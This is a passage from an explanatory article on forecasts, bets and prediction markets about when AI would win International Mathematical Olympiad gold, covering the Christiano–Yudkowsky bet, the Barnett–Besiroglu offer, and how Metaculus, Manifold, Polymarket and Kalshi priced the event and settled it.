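Another commenter would have bet the other way, that an AI was more likely to solve the hardest problem than to win gold. Juries choose problems that are hard for people, and some of these are trivial for machines. Problem 3 in 2005, for example, was an inequality with a one-line proof, provided somebody had already programmed the standard method for that type. Christiano largely accepted the point. He guessed a 10% chance that such an inequality would appear in the hardest position within the four years, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would then solve it. Together these give 5%, which is more than the 4% he had announced for solving the hardest problem by any method, but he didn't change the 4%.

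Other readers thought both men's forecasts were too low. One believed that most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%. Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky's opinion to be the unusual one. Another reader said 30%, a better forecast than either man's, but gave as a reason only an intuition that the problem would be easier than most people thought.

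### What was at stake

Under the log score, the two forecasts for gold compare as follows.

| Forecast for gold | Cost if AI wins gold (bits) | Cost if it does not (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 8% | 3.64 | 0.12 |
| Yudkowsky, 16% | 2.64 | 0.25 |
| Difference | 1.00 in Yudkowsky's favour | 0.13 in Christiano's favour |

Yudkowsky would therefore gain one bit if AI won gold, and Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit if it didn't. The terms were fair to both, although they look generous to Yudkowsky, because each expected to gain by his own probabilities. Christiano saw a 92% chance of gaining 0.13 bits and an 8% chance of losing 1, for an expected gain of 0.04 bits. Yudkowsky's expected gain was 0.05 bits.

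These are tiny amounts. During the 2021 exchange, Christiano considered a series of eight such bets in which he said 4% and Yudkowsky said 12%. He calculated that he would come out ahead by a factor of two if none of the events happened, and that Yudkowsky would come out ahead by a factor of about 1.5 if one did. They agreed on only one question to bet on.

Christiano wrote in his original post that one bit means somebody who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. A reader objected that this was far too strong, since neither man had put much work into his forecast. Christiano agreed and moved the remark to a footnote. He said the bet was really testing a few hours of his thinking against a few hours of Yudkowsky's, rather than their overall views of AI.

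### How the reasons held up

Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted a long comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market on Manifold. He called his first snap judgment "a classic case of overestimating difficulty for tasks in your domain". He thought this bias and a wish to be consistent had also lowered his final forecast of 8%. But he didn't think the bias was the main reason he might lose. Public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected four years earlier.

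He also said he had been afraid that a fairly traditional automatic prover would win gold in a year when the cutoff was 28 or lower. He had thought it quite possible that AI would solve problems 1 and 4, geometry, and the more mechanical kinds of algebra and number theory, but very unlikely that a language model would solve hard ad hoc combinatorics. Google DeepMind's 2024 result fitted these expectations well, since its systems missed only the two combinatorics problems. Christiano estimated that these abilities are enough for gold in 10 to 20% of years.

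Four complete solutions were not enough for gold in any year from 2023 to 2025, so the lucky year that Christiano worried about did not come. Language models won gold in 2025 with five. They still had some luck with the paper. More than 15% of human contestants solved problem 3, the highest share for any problem 3 in ten years, according to a comment by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI reproduced in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*. Epoch AI also judged that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. In this respect the paper closely resembled the 2015 paper, on which a system could score 35 points without making any progress on the last problem. If a second problem had been as hard as the sixth, Google and OpenAI would probably both have scored 28, and the bet would have depended on how far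 the gold cutoff fell.

Christiano's other forecast, a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem by 2025, came out right. AlphaProof solved problem 6 in 2024, but Christiano's rule counted problem 3 as the hardest instead if it was in combinatorics and problem 6 was in algebra, as happened that year. AlphaProof failed on problem 3. In 2025, no AI system solved problem 6. Christiano earned no credit for the forecast because Yudkowsky had given no number to compare with the 4%. AI systems solved the whole paper in July 2026, so the forecast would have failed if it had covered one more year.

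Yudkowsky's reasons are harder to assess because he gave so few. He had asked Christiano what ruled out AI mastering theorem proving with two shocking headlines a year apart. Roughly this happened in July 2024 and July 2025, a year later than the dates he had floated. AlphaProof was fairly close to the AlphaGo-like advance he had imagined, but it wasn't the system that won gold. His general point about foresight held up better than his guess about the method, since in November 2021 the gold was less than four years away and an expert who had looked carefully at the problems was 92% sure it would not happen in time.

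### The updates Christiano announced in advance

Christiano also wrote down in 2022 how an AI gold would change his mind on larger questions. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, from 25% to perhaps 40%. He would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. By a hard takeoff he meant, roughly, that the world economy doubles in a single year without first having doubled over four years. He would also conclude that his error bars were too narrow and that Yudkowsky had a point about the future being hard to predict.

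The first of these changes moves the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, a factor of two, and the change on hard takeoff is a factor of about 2.3. So he was promising to treat an AI gold as real but moderate evidence. To be consistent, he also had to make a small change in the other direction if no gold came. If there is an 8% chance that his estimate rises from 25% to 40%, it must fall to about 23.7% in the other 92% of cases to keep the average at 25%.

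He said the bet was uninformative on several other questions. He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for theorem proving, so they could not learn much from the result about the nature of intelligence. The bet would not test extrapolation, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate. Few people were working on theorem proving or expected to make money from it, so a jump there would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded and valuable fields. He described the bet as mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in.

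The systems that won gold in 2025 were general language models from two of the richest AI developers, which had invested heavily in one of the most crowded fields in technology. Their gold is more relevant to the questions Christiano set aside than one from a neglected field would have been, but it is weaker evidence for a hard takeoff. He had expected a gold to show that progress depends more on engineering effort in neglected places than on "a slow march of smooth ML scaling".

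He had also written that if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problem, he would update in the same direction but somewhat less, so 40% and 50% overstate what he had committed to. A later comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* reported that the Manifold market had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming". Neither man seems to have published a fuller assessment. The announced numbers were also much less interesting by then. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* pointed out that many people were already well above 40% for 2040, and some gave 40% for dates like 2029.

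### A bet at even odds

Early in 2023 a contributor to the web forum LessWrong bet $500 at even odds that AI would win IMO gold by 2026. Michael Vassar, a former president of the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, took the other side. They adapted their terms from a Metaculus question but dropped its requirement that the AI be open-source, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed to settle any dispute. Someone who accepts even odds should believe the chance is above 50%, so this was a much stronger forecast than Yudkowsky's, although it came more than a year later, when language models were better.

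The contributor argued that good reasoning needs intuition, which supplies a first guess, and search, which improves the guess with further thought. On this view, language models already had good enough intuition but searched poorly, because they would write out one attempt from beginning to end and throw it all away if it failed. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, had shown how a program with good search can improve its own intuition by practising against itself, and the contributor thought the same should work wherever a computer can check the answers. The contributor said in advance that losing the bet would suggest that AI needed good search algorithms rather than bigger models. Christiano joined the discussion and said that if models still couldn't reason well enough for the IMO, he would instead take it as a sign that they needed to be larger. He also said that a gold as early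 as 2023 would make him expect transformative AI well before 2030.

Another participant made a rough estimate from how long problems take people, counting an ordinary school problem as 1, an IMO problem as about 100 and a typical research problem as about 10,000. The participant rated OpenAI's GPT-3 at 1 and GPT-4 at 10, which would put GPT-5 at 100, the IMO level, and found this conclusion uncomfortable. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a few weeks after a different, experimental model of the company's had reached gold level.

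The July 2025 result came in time for the LessWrong contributor to win. The theory also held up reasonably well, since AlphaProof learned by practising on checkable problems and the 2025 systems explored their ideas at much greater length than earlier models. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* quotes Mikhail Samin, who also bet in 2023 and had put the chance of an AI gold by 2027 at more than 70%.

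### The Barnett–Besiroglu offer

In April 2022 the AI researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, a reply to a post whose author thought it more than 30% likely that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. They listed seven milestones and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one would happen by a given date. The odds were even for 1 January 2026, or 3:1 in their own favour for 1 January 2030.

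An IMO gold medal was one of the seven items on the list. It followed Christiano's terms and did not require the AI to be open-source. Barnett later reviewed the list and found fault with nearly every item.

| Milestone | Barnett's view in hindsight |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge | Guessing alone scores 25%, and scores were rising fast |
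| A training run that would cost $1 billion, or use more than 10³⁰ calculations | The existing trend would get there in about 3.5 years |
| Over 90% on the MATH benchmark without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine |
| Over 80% on the competition-level tasks in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt | Wrong programs can pass the tests |
| IMO gold | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
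| A robot that unloads a dishwasher reliably at near-human speed | Still a sound prediction |
| A self-driving Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most human drivers cover far more than that in a lifetime |

Two people accepted. Tomás B., a LessWrong user, bet $500 against $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version. At those odds Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning the later bet to break even, and Barnett said he expected to lose it. Some readers therefore wondered what the offer was meant to refute, since a person who thinks dangerous AI is 30% likely has no obvious reason to accept even odds on a different list of events. Barnett answered that AI developers would pass these milestones well before they had anything able to transform the economy, so anyone who expected dangerous AI within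 a few years should consider the milestones easy to reach.

MATH was the first item to go against Barnett. The best score had been 6.9%, and in June 2022 Google's language model Minerva scored above 50%. Barnett then read the test problems, which he hadn't done before making the offer. Many were so simple that an ordinary calculation program could solve them. He also realised that the old record had come from GPT-2, a small model that was already out of date. He cut his estimate of his chance of winning to about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 one, and by November he thought he would probably lose.

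In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which averaged 86.4% on MMLU, and Barnett conceded two days later. He hadn't strictly lost, because the average covered 57 subjects, one of which could have been below 80%, and the MATH condition was still open. But he expected both conditions to be met soon, thought winning on a technicality would not be interesting, and didn't want people to spend years announcing that he had lost. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023, and both men paid. They conceded mainly because of progress on MMLU and MATH, and partly because of the growing cost of training runs. The IMO played no part in the outcome, though AI reached gold level there more than five months before the 2026 deadline, which would have counted as one of the two milestones needed to beat them.

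Barnett was shocked at how poor his reasoning had been on nearly every item. Like Christiano, he greatly revised his forecast after going through the actual test questions. That review took each of them a few hours at most, and they could have done it before forecasting.

The APPS item is also the closest thing to a public wager on programming contests. No named people seem to have made a comparable bet on the IOI, the ICPC or Codeforces rankings, perhaps because programming had no public goal as well known as the IMO Grand Challenge.

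### How much the wagers prove

People who bet on a forecast have to define its terms. Christiano had to specify which problem would count as the hardest, and Barnett and Besiroglu had to define what counted as a broken dish. Bets also show who is willing to back a forecast with money. One commenter on *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, who worked on robots, predicted that AI would not win IMO gold by 2026 or even by 2030, nor pass 90% on MATH. Helm-Burger offered this person the same bet he had made with Barnett and Besiroglu, but the commenter said they weren't interested in betting money.

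But refusing a bet isn't good evidence of insincerity, especially for people who expect AI to be catastrophic. Helm-Burger had to commit $1,500 for almost eight years to win $500, and someone who thinks the world may end before then would put little value on the winnings. In another bet, Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan avoided this problem by having Caplan pay at the start. Yudkowsky must pay him back a larger sum if the world still exists in 2030. Few people arrange bets this way. Barnett was later surprised that so few readers had accepted his offer, since anyone familiar with the benchmarks could probably have seen how poor his predictions were. A commenter was also surprised, because so many LessWrong members expected powerful AI soon.

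People who bet also choose each other and the question. Christiano called this adverse selection because Yudkowsky had picked the prediction of Christiano's that he disagreed with most. A loss on that prediction is weaker evidence about Christiano's judgment of AI in general than a loss on a randomly chosen question would be. The two had also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could be embarrassed in turn, but found none that would be settled in time.

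A bet only compares the two people who made it. Yudkowsky beat Christiano with a forecast that allowed an 84% chance of no gold. He would have lost by 1.6 bits to the LessWrong contributor, who gave gold a 50% chance, a larger margin than his win over Christiano.

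## Forecasting questions and prediction markets

Forecasting sites collect predictions from many people, who can revise them as often as they like. Metaculus and Manifold followed AI at the olympiads most closely, and their records show how expectations changed between 2021 and 2026.

Metaculus users forecast without betting. When a question asks for a date, each forecaster spreads their probability over the possible dates, and the site combines these forecasts into one distribution. The community median is the date with half of the combined probability before it and half after. On Manifold, a prediction market, traders use play money called mana (Ṁ) to buy YES or NO shares. A YES share pays Ṁ1 if the event happens, so somebody who thinks the chance is 60% has a reason to buy at Ṁ0.40, and their buying pushes the price up. People usually read the price of a YES share as the probability of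 the event.

### Metaculus on IMO gold

Metaculus opened the question *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) in March 2021 and *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024) in August 2024, about a week after Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof's result. The table gives the community medians for both questions and for a similar one about the IOI. The July figures for 2021 to 2024 come from a list posted on X after OpenAI's announcement in 2025 and reproduced in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*.

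| Date of forecast | IMO gold, open-source AI | IMO gold, publicly available model | IOI gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 2043 | — | — |
| July 2022 | 2029 | — | — |
| July 2023 | 2028 | — | — |
| July 2024 | 2026 | — | — |
| October 2024 | July 2026 | — | — |
| December 2024 | — | November 2025 | — |
| Winter 2024–25 | — | — | 7 January 2026 |
| Final IOI forecast | — | — | 28 November 2025 |
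| March 2025 | 2026 | 1 December 2025 | Settled as 3 February 2025 |
| Early July 2025 | 21 June 2026 | 10 January 2026 | — |
| August 2025 | 15 August 2026 | — | — |
| November 2025 | 28 August 2026 | 24 July 2026 | — |

By far the largest change came in the first year, when the median for an open-source gold moved from 2043 to 2029. That year DeepMind announced AlphaCode, OpenAI's prover solved its two IMO problems, and Google's Minerva scored above 50% on the MATH benchmark. We can't tell from yearly figures how much each of these affected the forecast, though Minerva came out only weeks before the July 2022 figure.

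In July 2022 forecasters expected AI to take seven years to reach gold level, in 2023 five, and in 2024 two. It took three, two and one years from those dates, so they expected to wait at least twice as long as they had to. They also moved their median forecast earlier every year. A well-informed crowd's revisions should be hard to predict, because forecasters who can foresee an earlier median next year should move it now. Three revisions are too few to prove that this crowd was slow, but each year without a gold should have moved the median slightly later.

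This comparison is a little unfair, because the forecasters were predicting an open-source gold. The list on X ended with "Final result, July 2025: 2025", but the Metaculus question did not resolve when OpenAI and Google announced their results, because neither system was open-source. If the open models that reached gold level on new problems in July 2026 satisfy the question, the July 2024 median had the right year and the October 2024 median, from 281 forecasters, had the right month. The crowd was still very uncertain, with half its probability between March 2025 and October 2028, according to Metaculus.

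The strangest change in the table came around the 2025 contest. Before the contest, the median date was 21 June 2026. A month after two AI systems had reached gold level, the median had moved eight weeks later, to 15 August 2026. A forecaster could reasonably have made this change, because no open model had reached gold level at the contest and the next new problems were a year away.

But some of the forecasts were out of date. In October 2025 the middle half of the distribution still began on 26 June 2025, according to Metaculus. So a quarter of the crowd's probability was on dates more than three months in the past, although the question was still open. Without that quarter, the median would be the 62.5th percentile of the original distribution, which falls between August 2026 and March 2028. The published median looked better than it should have because people who had forecast early dates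 had not updated their forecasts.

Forecasters also neglected a smaller question, Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023), which asked when somebody would win the AIMO Prize's main award. In early July 2025 the crowd gave 17% to 2025, 32% to 2026, 23.8% to 2027 and 35.8% to 2028 or later, which adds up to 108.6%. By October the figure for 2026 had risen to 37%, but those for 2027 and for 2028 or later were unchanged to a tenth of a point, and only 20 people had made forecasts.

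The question about publicly available models also had few forecasters, 15 in December 2024 and 28 late in 2025. Over the seven months before the 2025 contest, their median forecast moved from November 2025 to January 2026, and by November 2025 it was 24 July 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, with full marks on the 2026 paper, on that day. The exact match is luck, since a forecaster who expected the 2026 contest to settle the question would naturally choose a date in July. The earliest median may also have been right, because DeepSeek released its open model at gold level in November 2025, although the problems had been public for four months by then.

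### Ten months late at the IOI

Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022) opened in September 2022, seven months after AlphaCode. In the winter of 2024–25, the median forecast from its 41 forecasters was 7 January 2026, with half their probability between 17 March 2025 and 16 June 2027. After OpenAI published o3's score on the 2024 tasks, Metaculus resolved the question with the date 3 February 2025. The final median forecast was 28 November 2025, almost ten months too late.

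The date fell in the earliest quarter of the crowd's distribution. One date in four should fall there, so a single miss doesn't show that the distribution was bad. But the median is a poor guide to the near future. Someone who read "January 2026" that winter and planned on a year's notice would have had a few weeks at most.

Traders on Manifold were slow to react even after the event. The site had a market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI*, on whether this would happen before 2026. About a month after OpenAI's paper came out, a trader posted it there and complained that apparently nobody on the site had noticed until then. The market settled as YES on 18 April. It had attracted only 27 traders, and the most successful made Ṁ588 in play money.

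Metaculus forecasters had a mediocre record on AI more generally. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the site, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers, according to Open Philanthropy (2023). *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* scored the crowd's forecasts on a scale where higher is better and zero is the score for treating every value in the range as equally likely. About 70% of the forecasts beat chance. The average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's settled questions with numerical answers or dates. That comparison is rough, because chance is easier to beat on questions that allow an absurdly wide range of answers.

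The same analysis found that the forecasts were no more accurate shortly before the answer was known than years before. Weather forecasts improve as the date approaches, but forecasts may improve this way only when there is some public warning of the event, and an AI company can keep a result to itself until the day it publishes.

### The price of a gold by the end of 2025

One of Manifold's founders created the site's main IMO market in February 2022 for the bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano soon traded in it himself, pushing the price down from 58% to 40%, and wrote in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that this "seems like a steal on the merits". He stopped at 40% even though he thought the true chance was 8%.

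His stated reason was that the trade would lock up his money for years. At a price of 40%, a NO share costs Ṁ0.60. By his own probabilities, it would be worth Ṁ0.92 on average, an expected profit of 53%. Over almost four years, that is under 12% a year, and a trader who is good at short-term questions can hope to earn more on those. If he had pushed the price down to 20%, the next NO share would have cost Ṁ0.80, with an expected return of under 4% a year. So a trader who is sure that a long-term price is wrong may have little reason to correct it fully.

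The founder agreed that this was a problem with all long-term markets. His suggested remedies included interest-free loans on small bets, loans against the value of long-term bets, and a fee on idle cash to make people invest it. Manifold did adopt loans. According to *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a trader who offered to buy Ṁ10,000 of YES at 70%, probably late in 2024, said they did so because loans had returned.

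Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* covered only the 2025 contest and had stricter rules. The next table shows both prices. Some dates are approximate, and "by" marks the latest date on which the price could have been at that level.

| Date | Gold at any IMO by the end of 2025 | Gold at IMO 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 58%, then 40% after Christiano's trade | — |
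| July 2024 | Jumps of 20 and 30 points | — |
| Turn of 2024–25 | 81–85% | 77% (by 31 January) |
| About February 2025 | 91% | — |
| Spring 2025 | 82% | 69%, then 52% |
| Early July 2025 | 45% (by 12 July) | 44% (by 1 July), then 38% (by 9 July) |
| 19 July 2025, after OpenAI's announcement | 93% | — |

The jumps in July 2024 followed news about AlphaProof. An online article reported that Google DeepMind had reached silver level, but the publisher retracted it. A trader posted the article, thinking it was either wrong or had broken an embargo, and the price rose 20 points. The price rose another 30 points when Google DeepMind announced the result.

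Near the peak, in February 2025, a paper excited some traders by reporting that AlphaGeometry 2 had solved 42 of the 50 geometry problems set at the IMO since 2000. One of them then worked out that the same system had competed the summer before. Google DeepMind had only just published the details, so the paper was much weaker news than it seemed. Orders were being filled at 91% at about this time, according to *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*.

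### Why the price fell before the gold

Between February and July 2025 the price halved, and then AI did what traders had grown less and less confident it would do.

The approaching deadline is a poor explanation for the drop in price in April and May. The price of an event with a deadline normally falls as chances to meet the deadline pass. But nobody could win gold at IMO 2025 before July, so no chance was lost in those months.

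Doubts about how the markets would settle also don't fully explain their low prices. The main market would pay out if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. According to *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, one trader argued that nobody could be more than 80% sure what those two would consider fair, and such doubts could hold a price down. But the price of the market on the 2025 contest fell from 77% to 38% even though that market didn't depend on either man and had fairly clear rules. They required the contest's time limits, no internet access and a report of the result within a month.

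The traders did have some bad news to react to in late March, when researchers reported that leading language models had scored under 5% on the 2025 US olympiad, which helps to select the US team for the IMO. In Manifold's comments, one trader attributed the low scores to training on short-answer problems and thought that AlphaProof was still the best hope. Another commenter, on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, listed reasons to doubt AlphaProof: it couldn't do combinatorics, it had arguably been lucky with problem 6 in 2024, and it had taken days.

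Better results also appeared, but they seem to have influenced traders less. At the start of April, Gemini 2.5 scored about 25% on the same US exam. One trader was suspicious of the score because the model was tested two weeks after the exam and did much better than models released earlier. Google later claimed 49% for Deep Think, which it had not yet released.

A fall from 77% to 38% cuts the odds by a factor of about 5.5. To justify it, the news of those months would have to be about 5.5 times as likely if AI was going to miss gold as if it was going to win it. The US olympiad scores don't seem to be nearly such strong evidence, because they came from publicly available models and the companies could enter unreleased ones. Traders may also have worried that no company had announced an attempt, although companies have little reason to do so in advance.

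Still, traders could hardly have known about the system that OpenAI used. Noam Brown, one of its researchers, said that people at leading AI companies usually know what is possible months before everyone else. But he said this result used recently developed techniques and surprised even many researchers at OpenAI. Mikhail Samin, who had bet on an AI gold in 2023, however, called the IMO markets "incredibly underpriced, especially for the past year".

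The traders' 38% forecast had a log loss of 1.4 bits. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast from 2022 had a loss of 5.4 bits on the same event, but traders in July 2025 had three more years of evidence. A fairer comparison is with the 40% at which Christiano left the price in February 2022, which would have had a loss of 1.3 bits. That price may not reflect foresight, though, because a new site with few traders and a distant deadline could easily have had a price near 40% whatever the evidence was. Even somebody as confident as Christiano did not find it worth pushing the price further.

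Manifold says its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. This is a claim about calibration, which means that events priced at 40%, for example, happen about 40% of the time. A site can be well calibrated over thousands of markets on elections and sport even if its prices on AI are all too low, and the result of one AI market isn't enough to tell whether they are.

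Dated prices have a more modest use, which is to help protect against hindsight. In *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter wrote that the headline result "was obviously going to happen" and was no news to anyone paying attention. Another replied that the Manifold price had been about 40% just before. The first commenter accepted that many people hadn't expected a gold so soon, but had bought YES at around 20%, which gave them some grounds for calling it obvious. This commenter had expected language models to manage hard proofs with routine techniques, but still doubted that the models would invent new mathematical concepts.

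### Real money and a different question

Traders might be more careful with real money. In spring 2025 a trader on Manifold pointed out that the chance of an AI gold was 30% on real-money markets and 70% on Manifold. Another replied that the real-money markets were probably about open-source AI.

The largest market was on Polymarket, where people bet with real money. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* reports that it had 929 traders and about $1 million in volume. The market asked whether "any AI" would get a gold medal by the end of 2025, but the outcome depended on whether the IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize had been won. At the end, a YES share cost a tenth of a cent, about five months after two AI systems had scored 35 points. The price was reasonable because neither challenge had been won, but a reader who took it as a forecast of what AI could do would have been badly misled.

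Polymarket's version for 2026 was much smaller, with 99 traders and about $6,000 of volume by June 2026. YES cost 82 cents at that point, according to Struct. In July several AI models got full marks. On 29 July, Orrery's *The market moved* gave the price as 57 cents, so YES had become cheaper even though AI had done far better than the headline required. A single trade can move the price a long way in a market this small. In April the market had only $2,600 of orders on offer, according to Orrery.

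### Markets on harder achievements

Markets on achievements beyond gold were often too small to be informative. Manifold's *Will an AI score 1st place on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025?* was a market on whether an AI would score at least as many points as the best human. The price was 26% with four traders and 11% with eight, who had by then exchanged Ṁ247 in total. Manifold gave every new user Ṁ1,000, so any newcomer could have set the price almost wherever they wanted. The low price turned out to be right, since three Chinese contestants had perfect scores that year and the best AI systems had 35 points.

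Some prices make sense only alongside others. In Manifold's *Google beats OpenAI in the IMO 2025?*, the 48% price of YES mostly reflected the chance of a tie, in which YES would pay half. A related market, in which a tie paid nothing, was at 2%. If Google had a 2% chance of winning outright, the other 46 percentage points must have come from ties that pay half, which implies a 92% chance of a tie. Traders were probably this confident because both companies had already announced that they scored 35 points.

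In programming, Manifold traders put the chance of a perfect score by OpenAI at the 2025 IOI at 32% in August 2025, down 18 points in a day, according to the list of related markets on *Open-Source AI model gets perfect IMO 2026 score?*. OpenAI's system finished sixth. Manifold also had a market on the top AI score on Codeforces at the end of 2025. There seems to have been no market on the ICPC World Finals, where AI beat every human team in September 2025.

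Metaculus asked when an AI would get a perfect score in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for undergraduates in North America. In November 2025, the median forecast was 10 March 2028. Slightly earlier, the median was 24 January 2028, with half the probability between March 2026 and January 2035. The 48 forecasters evidently disagreed widely about how hard it would be to go from a high score to a perfect one.

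Manifold's *Perfect score achieved by an AI model in the International Math Olympiad*, a market on full marks at the 2026 IMO, was larger, with 195 traders and Ṁ120,000 of volume by February 2026. The price was 62% then, and one trader found it "weird how stable this has been", at 60–70% for a year. It stayed there even though AI went from missing gold by a point to winning the ICPC in that time. Traders may have expected this much progress, and they may also have been copying one another. One trader who bought a little NO admitted to being "too much of a coward" and to being swayed too much by people who bet heavily on the other side.

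Several of the arguments in the comments came from bots. One wrote that 63% was too high, partly because AI models had solved only two of ten research-level problems on their own in a recent test called First Proof. It also wrote, wrongly, that AlphaProof had won gold with 28 points, which was a silver-level score. Other bots, which called themselves a forecasting collective, described 72% as defensible because AlphaProof had achieved "near-perfect" scores in 2024. Human traders complained about spam. A bot had also traded on the 2025 contest. It noted a price of 63% and offered to buy YES at 65%, and its only evidence was that AI was learning fast. Bots that start from the current price can make it look better supported than it is.

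Manifold traders were more doubtful that an open-weight model would get a perfect score. They put the probability at 46% in August 2025, when the market had ten traders, and at 43% in April 2026, when it had 67. RedNote's model scored a perfect 42 in July 2026, but the company had not released it by the time of the exam. For a perfect score by any model, the 62% price gave a log loss of 0.7 bits, half the loss from the 38% price a year earlier.

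## How the wording of questions decided who was right

Eliezer Yudkowsky might have lost his bet with Paul Christiano if he had not edited a comment in 2021. He first gave a probability of "at least 16%" that an AI would meet the IMO Grand Challenge, then noticed that its rules required the AI to be open-source before the first day of the contest. He called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle", according to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, and changed his forecast to whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. No AI met the Grand Challenge's conditions in 2025, so under those rules Christiano, at 8%, would have beaten Yudkowsky, at 16%, by about an eighth of a bit. Yudkowsky instead won by one bit under the terms they adopted.

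People used "AI wins IMO gold" to mean several different events. Some happened months apart, and at least one doesn't seem to have happened yet. A forecast can be fairly graded only against the event the forecaster had in mind.

### Open source and public access

In July 2025, members of the Lean community discussed what Google DeepMind's 35 points meant for the Grand Challenge. Thaman (2025), in *gdm claims gold medal*, found the result very impressive but thought a proprietary model didn't qualify. Another participant suggested relaxing both the open-source rule and the Lean rule, since the IMO had verified the proofs. Thaman replied that nobody could waive agreed criteria after the event, and Kevin Buzzard defended both rules. Junyan Xu thought the Grand Challenge was "sort of dead" anyway.

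This was awkward for traders, because Polymarket's $1 million market relied on the Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize to settle it. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, a smaller real-money market that would pay out if an AI won gold before 2026, also relied on them. Its rules named the "IMO Grand Challenge Committee" and XTX Markets, the sponsor of the AIMO Prize, as the bodies that would verify the result. In spring 2025 YES cost about 30 cents on Kalshi, while traders on Manifold put the chance of a gold at about 70%. If Kalshi's traders agreed with that 70%, their price implies a 43% chance that one of the two bodies would recognise the gold in time, which neither did.

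Metaculus' question about an open-source gold was still open in November 2025, with a median of 28 August 2026. Three models from the summer of 2026 might satisfy it, but none is a clear case:

- RedNote's dots-note-3.0 got full marks, but Chen reported only a promise to release it.
- Moonshot AI published the parameters of Kimi K3 on 27 July, according to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. That was twelve days after the first exam, too late for the Grand Challenge's rule on release.
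- DeepSeek V4 Flash scored one point above the cutoff, but AI models marked its proofs and only its best attempt at each problem counted.

A more lenient judge could have accepted DeepSeekMath-V2 in November 2025 for its score on that summer's exam. Developers can publish a model's parameters without its code or training data, so a stricter judge could reject all four.

A model can be available to the public without being open. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required only that some people outside the company could run the model. Access for external safety testers would be enough, but an internal system such as AlphaProof would not qualify. The market's creator settled it as NO on 29 July 2025 because no public model had come close to gold in MathArena's tests.

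One trader objected, citing a new paper on such a model, and asked for more time so that people could try clever prompts. The creator replied that the researchers had given the model hints. People who know the solutions can reveal information in a prompt, and could even paste in the solutions and ask the model to repeat them. The creator promised to pay YES bettors double their missed winnings if the same prompts also got the same models to gold or near it on the 2026 exam. This was a good test because nobody could have written those prompts with the 2026 solutions in mind.

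### Time limits and the form of the problems

Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points in 2024, one short of the gold cutoff, so time limits did not decide the outcome. If the cutoff had been 28, they would have had a gold-level score, but both Christiano's terms and the Grand Challenge would have excluded it because some solutions took up to three days.

One LessWrong commenter thought the time AlphaProof took was a weak objection to its result, since Google DeepMind could probably have divided the work among more machines. Another would have accepted this argument only if the company had actually done so. The IMO Grand Challenge set no limit on computing power, so it would have allowed extra machines. AlphaProof took three days, 16 times as long as the four and a half hours contestants get, so 16 times as many machines could have finished within the contestants' time if the work divided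 perfectly. But AlphaProof also trained on variations of each contest problem, and later rounds of training build on earlier ones, so the gain from extra machines might have been much smaller.

The 2024 result also led to a dispute about whether the system had received part of the solution. Problem 6 defines a certain kind of function f on the rational numbers. Contestants had to find the smallest whole number c such that, for every such function, f(r) + f(−r) takes at most c different values. The answer is 2, and the Lean statement that AlphaProof proved already contained it. Some readers concluded that people had supplied the answer, which would have helped considerably, because finding it is often a good part of an olympiad problem.

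Timothy Gowers, who helped mark the solutions, explained that nobody had told AlphaProof what to prove. It generated several hundred guesses, many of them equivalent, eliminated a lot of them by finding simple counterexamples, and then worked on the short list that remained. So AlphaProof did find the answer, although people had translated the rest of the problem.

Forecasters had different rules about translating problems into Lean. According to *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano would have conceded whether the AI worked in Lean or in ordinary language. The Grand Challenge required Lean, whereas the AIMO Prize required ordinary language. Polymarket and Kalshi therefore relied on two bodies whose requirements no single entry could have satisfied together.

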